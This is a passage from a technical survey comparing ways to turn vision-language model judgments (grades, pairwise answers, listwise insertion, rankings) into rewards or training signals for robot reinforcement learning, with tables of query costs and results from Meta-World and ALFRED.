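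Luu and colleagues gave ERL-VLM and RL-VLM-F the same judge and the same number of queries, 10,000 for each Meta-World task and 1,500 in total for 20 ALFRED tasks. ERL-VLM outperformed the alternatives on two of three Meta-World tasks and roughly matched RL-VLM-F on the third, opening a drawer. It also outperformed them on all four types of ALFRED task, where RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing from 75 queries per task. Each pair query shows two images or trajectories, so ERL-VLM achieved these results with half as much visual input as RL-VLM-F.

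However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using grades instead of pairs. For sweeping a cube into a hole, the grading prompt described the cube lying on the hole, while the pairwise prompt asked about minimising the distance between them. The team used two grades for some tasks and three for others, and their tests show that the number of grades affects the results. Each method had only three training runs per task. On a physical Sawyer arm, ERL-VLM beat imitation learning and a reward given only at the end of a demonstration, but the team didn't test pairs on the arm.

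The team varied the number of grades on two tasks, and on both, four grades worked worse than the best smaller number. With four, Gemini sometimes graded a successful state "bad" or "very bad". If a VLM can reliably sort images into only about three levels, ranking five random frames may require finer distinctions than it can make. Showing the VLM the images side by side could help, as it did in Wang, Zhan and colleagues' tests with robot videos.

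Luu and colleagues also had Gemini grade the same expert trajectories ten times at temperature 0. The grades matched the simulator's success or failure labels 90% of the time for sweeping, 65% for the drawer and 67% for football. These figures varied by only about four percentage points between repeats, and the team concluded that the inconsistencies were minor. But if the grades are stable and about a third of them are wrong for the drawer and football, many of those errors must be systematic. Some may be harmless, because Gemini could grade a drawer "good" slightly before the simulator counts it as open and still put the images in the right order.

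### Building a list from pairwise answers

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, get a ranking without asking for one. Their method, LiRE, shows the judge two segments of 25 time steps and asks which is better or whether they are equal. It then builds a list by binary insertion:

1. The list starts with one segment.
2. The program draws a new segment and compares it with one in the middle of the list.
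3. If the judge calls them equal, the new segment joins that one's group. If the new segment is better, the search continues in the upper half, and if it is worse, in the lower half.
4. The program repeats the comparison in the remaining half until it finds the segment's place, then draws another segment.

Placing a segment in a list of g groups takes at most ⌈log₂(g + 1)⌉ answers. Without ties, a list of M segments therefore takes at most ⌈log₂ 2⌉ + ⌈log₂ 3⌉ + … + ⌈log₂ M⌉ answers.

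| Length of list | Answers needed for insertion, at most | Answers needed to compare every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 25 | 45 |
| 26 | 99 | 325 |
| 50 | 237 | 1,225 |

Insertion saves few comparisons at the list lengths Katkuri and colleagues used, but many for long lists. Allowing ties saves more. Choi and colleagues started a new list after every 100 answers, and each list held about 47 segments on average, in roughly nine groups of tied segments. Each answer yielded about 11 training pairs.

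LiRE fits the implied pairs, as rank-breaking does, but with a different formula for the probability of a preference:

P(i above j) = R_i / (R_i + R_j)

R_i is the segment's total reward, which the network keeps positive. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the judge's answer, and a tie counts as half a preference in each direction. The formula is still Luce's choice rule, but the reward is now the weight w instead of the logarithm of w. If the judge prefers A to B nine times out of ten, the usual loss makes A's score 2.2 higher, while LiRE's loss makes A's reward nine times as large. The linear formula makes the differences between good segments larger.

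Choi and colleagues tested the list and the formula separately, using 500 answers per task and an offline learning algorithm. The table gives the average success rate over eight Meta-World tasks. An epoch is one pass through the reward model's training data.

| Data and formula | 300 epochs | 5,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, exponential formula | 40% | 57% |
| Lists, exponential formula | 46% | 75% |
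| Separate pairs, linear formula | 54% | no figure |
| Lists, linear formula | 75% | 81% |

With the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula and long training, lists raised average success by 18 points for the same number of answers. This is the strongest evidence from robot learning that overlapping comparisons are more useful than separate ones. The judge never saw more than two segments at once, so the gain doesn't require a joint prompt.

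The team also tried a listwise loss based on Plackett-Luce. It assigns each segment a target score according to its rank, then trains the reward model to match the resulting probabilities of coming first. Unlike the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, it assumes equal steps between ranks and ignores every choice after the first. The listwise loss averaged 67% against 75% for the pair loss, but nearly all of the gap came from one task, pressing a button behind a wall.

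Choi and colleagues' labels came from a program rather than a VLM. The program computed them from the simulator's reward and declared a tie when two segments were close. In a small additional test, one author instead gave 200 answers per method on a button-pressing task. With the exponential formula, lists reached 78% and separate pairs 38%.

A VLM could make insertion less reliable. The first comparison decides which half of the list the new segment goes into, and later answers can't correct a mistake. Mistakes are usually harmless if the judge follows Plackett-Luce, since most then move a segment by only a place or two. A judge that sometimes misreads obvious differences could put a good segment near the bottom. LiRE lost less performance than separate pairs when Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of answers at random, but they didn't test errors that recur for the same kind of image.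 Its advantage also shrank when they made the judge call more pairs equal, which matters if a VLM's answers include many ties.

### Training the policy without a reward model

If reward models copy a judge's mistakes, one option is to train without a reward model. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents PLARE, which trains a policy directly on pairwise answers. Gemini receives the first, middle and last frames of two recorded segments and answers a two-stage prompt like RL-VLM-F's. It can also call the segments equal.

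The training loss looks like Bradley-Terry, but the policy's own action probabilities take the place of the reward. A segment's score is

S = α Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t | s_t)

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, γ discounts later steps and α sets the scale. Training makes the actions in the preferred segment more probable relative to those in the other one. An additional setting, λ, adjusts the influence of the rejected segment. One could put the same scores into a Plackett-Luce likelihood, so PLARE's approach doesn't rule out rankings.

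On four Meta-World tasks with 10,000 comparisons each, PLARE averaged 70% and RL-VLM-F 62% using the same labels. The team tuned PLARE's regularisation for each task and notes that RL-VLM-F's reward model probably needs more tuning for offline data. PLARE has no reward model to score new behaviour, so the unlabelled recordings can't contribute to training as they do when a reward model labels them.

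The measurements of the judge are more useful for assessing joint rankings. Gemini rated 3% of pairs as equal for opening a drawer, about 10% for opening a door, 11% for sweeping and 36% for sliding a plate. Leaving out these ties raised success by 1 to 5 points, most on the plate task, although these differences are small for four training runs. At 36%, a list of five random segments would contain three or four tied pairs on average, and a forced ranking would order all of them.

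Gemini's labels were about 70% correct on the drawer, door and sweeping tasks, but success with perfect labels was only 2 points higher for the drawer, compared with 14 for the door and 19 for sweeping.

### Comparisons that need no judge

*Robometer*, published at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, takes its comparisons from how the data were collected. It ranks a successful demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task, a video that matches the instruction above one that shows a different task, and a normal video above a version in which part of it runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work. The program randomly places the better video first or second, so position doesn't reveal the answer.

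The reward model is a VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, with added outputs. One output predicts the progress in each frame and is trained on demonstrations in which progress rises steadily from start to end. Another takes two videos and predicts which is better. Training adds the losses for these two outputs to a third loss for detecting success. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, the comparison output doesn't subtract one video's score from the other's, so its preferences need not be transitive. The robot's reward comes from the progress output, which benefits from the comparisons because both outputs share a network.

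An ablation on new scenes and robots measured how well the final rewards ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Training on progress alone gave a Kendall's τ of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54 without any failed attempts in the data, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The progress-only model tracked progress within successful videos closely (a correlation of 0.93) but barely separated success from failure. Absolute labels and comparisons thus provide different information, so a system that collects rankings from a VLM might also benefit from some absolute labels, such as a few known successes.

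In a smaller simulated version of this experiment, the reward models that ranked attempts better also trained policies faster on two new tasks, with five runs each. This supports testing how well a reward model ranks new behaviour before using compute to train policies.

### Using the ranking itself as the training signal

*Oracle-RLAIF* (2025) fine-tunes models that answer questions about videos. An AI judge ranks several answers to the same question, and the training algorithm converts each answer's rank into an advantage, a number that determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely. The method does not fit a reward model.

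A Plackett-Luce model estimates the gap between two answers from how often the judge reverses their order. A rank-based advantage depends only on each answer's place in the ranking, so a near-tie between first and second counts as much as a large difference. The advantage also applies only to the answers ranked together, so a robot trained this way would need a judge for every new batch of behaviour, whereas a reward model can score images that the judge never saw.

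### What each question costs and what it can reveal

The next table compares four ways to have a VLM order the same five images. It shows the number of answers each method needs. A two-stage prompt like those in ERL-VLM and PLARE would need two requests per answer.

| Question | Answers | Images sent | Ties | Position bias between images | Check for inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ranking | 1 | 5 | Forced into an order | Possible across five places | Repeat the list in a new order |
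| Grades, as in ERL-VLM | 5 | 5 | Same grade | None | Grade an image again |
| Insertion, as in LiRE | Up to 8 | Up to 16 | Same group | Possible, can swap the two | Needs extra comparisons |
| Every pair, with PLARE's tie option | 10 | 20 | Recorded as ties | Possible, can swap the two | Look for cycles |

Insertion hides cycles just as a joint ranking does, because it skips the comparisons that could contradict the list. PLARE's random pairs rarely overlap, so they wouldn't reveal cycles either. To find cycles, a team would have to ask the judge about every pair in a group. Insertion is also sensitive to the order in which segments are shown. If the program always showed the new segment first, a judge that favours the first item would push every new segment up the list.

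The main advantage of joint ranking is that it saves time and, less importantly, money. PLARE's 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours. At that rate, the 728 requests in one of Katkuri and colleagues' runs would take about 45 minutes, while asking separately about all ten pairs in each list of five would take over seven hours. A program could send many of the pairs at once, but insertion has to wait for each answer before choosing the next comparison in the same list.

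A compromise would be to ask the VLM for one joint ranking of five images, then ask about the four neighbouring pairs separately, with a tie option. This takes five answers instead of the ten needed to compare every pair, and the four extra answers cover the pairs where a forced guess is most likely. It could also catch a bad image that the VLM wrongly ranked first, if the VLM judges that image correctly when it sees only two. None of these teams has tried this.
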